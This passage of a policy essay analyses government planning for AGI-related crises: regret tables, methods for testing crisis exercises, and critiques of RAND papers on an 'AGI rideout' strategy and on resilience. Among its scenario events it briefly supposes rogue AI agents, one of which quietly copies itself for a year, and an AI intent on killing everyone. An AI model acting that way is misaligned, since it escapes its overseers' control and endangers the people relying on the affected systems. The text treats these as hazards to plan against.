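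The answer also depends on which events are in the table. If the government removes the pathogen and the job losses, common capabilities still have the smallest maximum regret, 3, but they no longer have the best average score at any probability. The plan for rogue agents beats them when the chance of rogue agents is above 25%, and the plan for a state cyberattack beats them when it is below 60%. An agency that wanted a specialised plan could get this result by calling the exercise a "cyber review", which would exclude the two events that favour common capabilities.

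Splitting an event can do the same. Suppose officials replace "rogue agents" with three versions of it, in power stations, banks and hospitals, and give them all the same scores. If they treat the six events now in the table as equally likely, rogue agents have a total probability of 50%. That is above the 47% threshold, so the specialised plan wins, even though nobody has learned anything new about rogue agents.

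That kind of splitting doesn't affect the regret rule's choice, but adding one new event can change it. Suppose the new event is an agent that quietly copies itself for a year, and the three packages score 8, 4 and 3 against it. The largest regret for the common capabilities package rises to 5, while the largest regret for the rogue agent package stays at 4, so the rule now selects the rogue agent package.

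Officials should therefore agree on the list of events before comparing packages, and someone who doesn't benefit from any of the packages should review it. They should also check whether one point is worth the same in every column. If a pathogen could kill a million people and a cyberattack a few hundred, raising a score from 1 to 5 against the pathogen matters much more than raising one from 5 to 9 against the cyberattack.

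A real plan can also make another event more likely, which the table doesn't allow for. In *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warns against designing a strategy around only one of the problems that AGI raises. He says a crash programme to build AGI might keep America ahead but could spur China to race, while a moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let China pull ahead. In either case *q* depends on the plan, so a government can't estimate the probabilities first and choose a plan afterwards.

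### Testing the exercise itself

Exercises are a likely source of the scores in a regret table. Organisers can check in several ways whether a score reflects the plan or the way they set up the exercise.

Organisers can check a plan by giving the same players more than one trigger event. Keeping the same players removes the differences between groups that make RAND's published games hard to compare. In Robot Insurgency, players' approach to China changed depending on which culprit they considered, which suggests that this method can reveal large differences in how players respond. But players learn from the first event and may reuse their answers in the second. Organisers can have half the groups play the events in reverse order to see whether the order matters. Adding a second event turns a two-hour game into a four-hour one, and senior officials may refuse to stay.

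Random assignment avoids that problem because each group plays only one event. It is the best supported of these checks, because Lamparth and colleagues used it to show that China's attitude changed teams' decisions in a Taiwan crisis. The main drawback is the number of players needed. Suppose a recommendation would come up in 80% of groups under one event and 40% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95% confidence level, organisers would need about 23 groups per event, or 46 in all. With 13 players in each two-hour game, that is about 600 people and 1,200 player hours.

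Eastmere could not supply that many player hours, but RAND could, since its early games had already taken more. RAND would have to stop revising its scripts during the experiment and assign officials to events at random, even if a cyber official ended up with a biological virus.

Organisers could also let outsiders choose the event. Dewar and colleagues think knowing an organisation is crucial for finding its assumptions, but that outsiders may be better at naming changes that could make those assumptions false. They base this on experience, and followed it only partly in their own study, since everyone they consulted worked at RAND or was an Army officer assigned there. Outsiders may choose something physically impossible, and briefing them takes time and may reveal secrets. Eastmere could let its engineers veto impossible events but require a written reason, to discourage them from vetoing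 events that are merely embarrassing.

Players who don't know what event is coming can't prepare for it or bring only the specialists it calls for. The Army study took this idea further. Dewar and colleagues asked experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep, then to write ten yes-or-no questions whose answers would help them guess what the Army now did. The researchers hoped that withholding three decades of news would stop the experts from extrapolating current trends. Fourteen of the 16 experts finished all three rounds, and their questions gave the team several ways the Army's assumptions might fail. However, the study had no comparison group that knew the news, so it can't show how much withholding it helped.

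Secrecy can also waste a session if none of the players understands the subject, and players may mistake an unannounced exercise for a real emergency. Eastmere could announce the date, keep the simulated event secret and mark every message as part of an exercise. RAND would need to change its invitations too, because the title "Day After AGI" strongly hints at the cause of the crisis.

One unusual check is a run in which the expected event never happens. Players receive the same kinds of ambiguous signals as in other runs, but the cause is harmless. If eight out of ten teams activate the plan during an attack, that result is less reassuring if six out of ten also activate it on a quiet evening. The main reason for including such runs is that even useful warnings of a rare event are mostly false alarms, so an exercise that always contains an attack leaves out the more common case. Organisers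 should mix quiet runs with the others at random, or players will learn to expect an attack after the second briefing.

Quiet runs take a lot of time for what they reveal, because ten without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in four. The organisers also have to persuade busy people that an afternoon spent on a broken router was worthwhile. Eastmere should probably begin with its shift controllers, who can do a quiet run in an hour, and save its executives for the other checks.

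### Riding out the race to AGI

A government could also look for preparations that depend less on any one event, but these still rest on assumptions. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, describes seven strategies for superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions. Two other RAND papers from 2026 present their proposals as suited to a wide range of futures, and Dewar's method can be applied to them too.

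In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race, whatever course the technology takes. They propose making the AI industry and its supporting systems harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI down. They expect this to deter conflict and leave leaders with more options.

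The name comes from nuclear strategy. In a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller recalls that many people in the 1950s feared a surprise nuclear attack. By the late 1960s, both superpowers' arsenals were much more likely to survive one, so leaders had more options in a crisis. Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst, says time is an asset in this kind of situation.

The strategy assumes, first, that there will be time. Frelinger and Mueller expect an uneven and possibly long transition. If a country instead gained an overwhelming lead within weeks of reaching AGI, a rival that had survived the race intact might still be at that country's mercy. They consider belief in such a lead dangerous in itself because it encourages reckless behaviour. That is a good reason not to act on the belief without strong evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. A possible signpost would be a gap between the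 leading country's AI and its rivals' that widens every quarter.

It also assumes that protection can keep up with attack. Submarines helped nuclear forces survive because they were hard to find, but a large data centre stays in one place and uses as much electricity as a city. Copies of an AI model are easier to hide than a missile, but the computers that run it are not. The nuclear comparison therefore gives more reason to pursue the aim than to expect it to succeed.

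The third assumption is that governments have little control over the pace of development, as Mueller says in the podcast. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, which shows that developers can slow down but not that a government can make them. Root (2026) models the race mathematically in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading. If so, a strategy that takes the pace as given might miss a chance to change it.

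The main disaster Frelinger and Mueller have in mind is a war with China, though they acknowledge that AI raises other concerns. In the regret table, their strategy would probably do best against a state cyberattack and much worse against sudden job loss. The strategy is less tied to an exact event than a plan for one invasion or one virus would be, but how well it works still depends on the kind of event.

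### Jackson's marathon

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a broader case for resilience. Another RAND paper, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026), defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Jackson compares the race to develop advanced AI to a sprint, and countries' use of it to the marathon that follows. Accidents and misuse reduce the benefits along the way, so a country that limits the damage could overtake one that got the technology first.

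Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". When a system has many parts that interact in unexpected ways, and little slack to stop a failure from spreading, some serious accidents are inevitable however good its safety devices are. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that already have these traits. Jackson therefore recommends measures such as limiting how many orders an agent can place in an hour, keeping manual ways to run infrastructure, and fitting data centres with controls that can stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's.

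Many of these measures would help whether the cause was a rogue agent, a criminal or a careless employee. Jackson points out that most don't require anyone to identify the culprit first. This is an advantage over plans that differ for each culprit.

To show that resilience can win in the long run, he imagines a runner-up that gets the same AI later but has 5% lower costs from accidents. How much this helps depends on how large the costs are. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year and the leader gets it five years earlier. If accidents cost the leader $90 billion a year, it keeps $10 billion a year while the runner-up keeps $14.5 billion, and the runner-up's total gains overtake the leader's about 16 years after the leader gets AI. If accidents cost the leader $50 billion a year, overtaking takes 105 years. A 20% cost advantage would reduce that to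 30 years, so when accidents cost less, the runner-up would need to be much more resilient than the leader for this argument to matter.

In Jackson's harsher example, costs slightly exceed benefits, and the 5% advantage turns the runner-up's loss into a gain. That happens only if the winner's costs exceed its benefits by less than about 5.3%. Above that, both countries lose money, though the resilient one loses it more slowly.

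Jackson presents the 5% as an illustration and holds costs constant for simplicity. But the argument also depends on the runner-up eventually getting similar technology, and on the winner not using its head start to make its own AI safer. In the illustration, the runner-up bears no accident costs until it has the technology. Elsewhere he expects costs in the worse futures to spread across borders, so other countries' accidents might impose costs on the runner-up from the start.

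In all four of Jackson's futures, AI brings large benefits. He sets aside both extreme abundance and human extinction, though he doesn't call either impossible and argues that some measures would help there too. Still, a backup telephone network would be little use against an AI that intends to kill everyone. Someone who gives extinction a substantial probability would want to spend more on prevention, which Jackson supports but doesn't focus on.

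People also have to pay for his measures before they know which future they face. He acknowledges that a company may see little point in protecting itself if its neighbours' unprotected systems can still bring it down. Manual controls cost money every year, and they work only if staff keep practising with them.

Eastmere can cut off every outside agent within minutes without knowing which one is causing trouble, but it has to identify that agent before it can safely reconnect the others. This is why Jackson also asks infrastructure operators to build the skills to diagnose an AI incident quickly.
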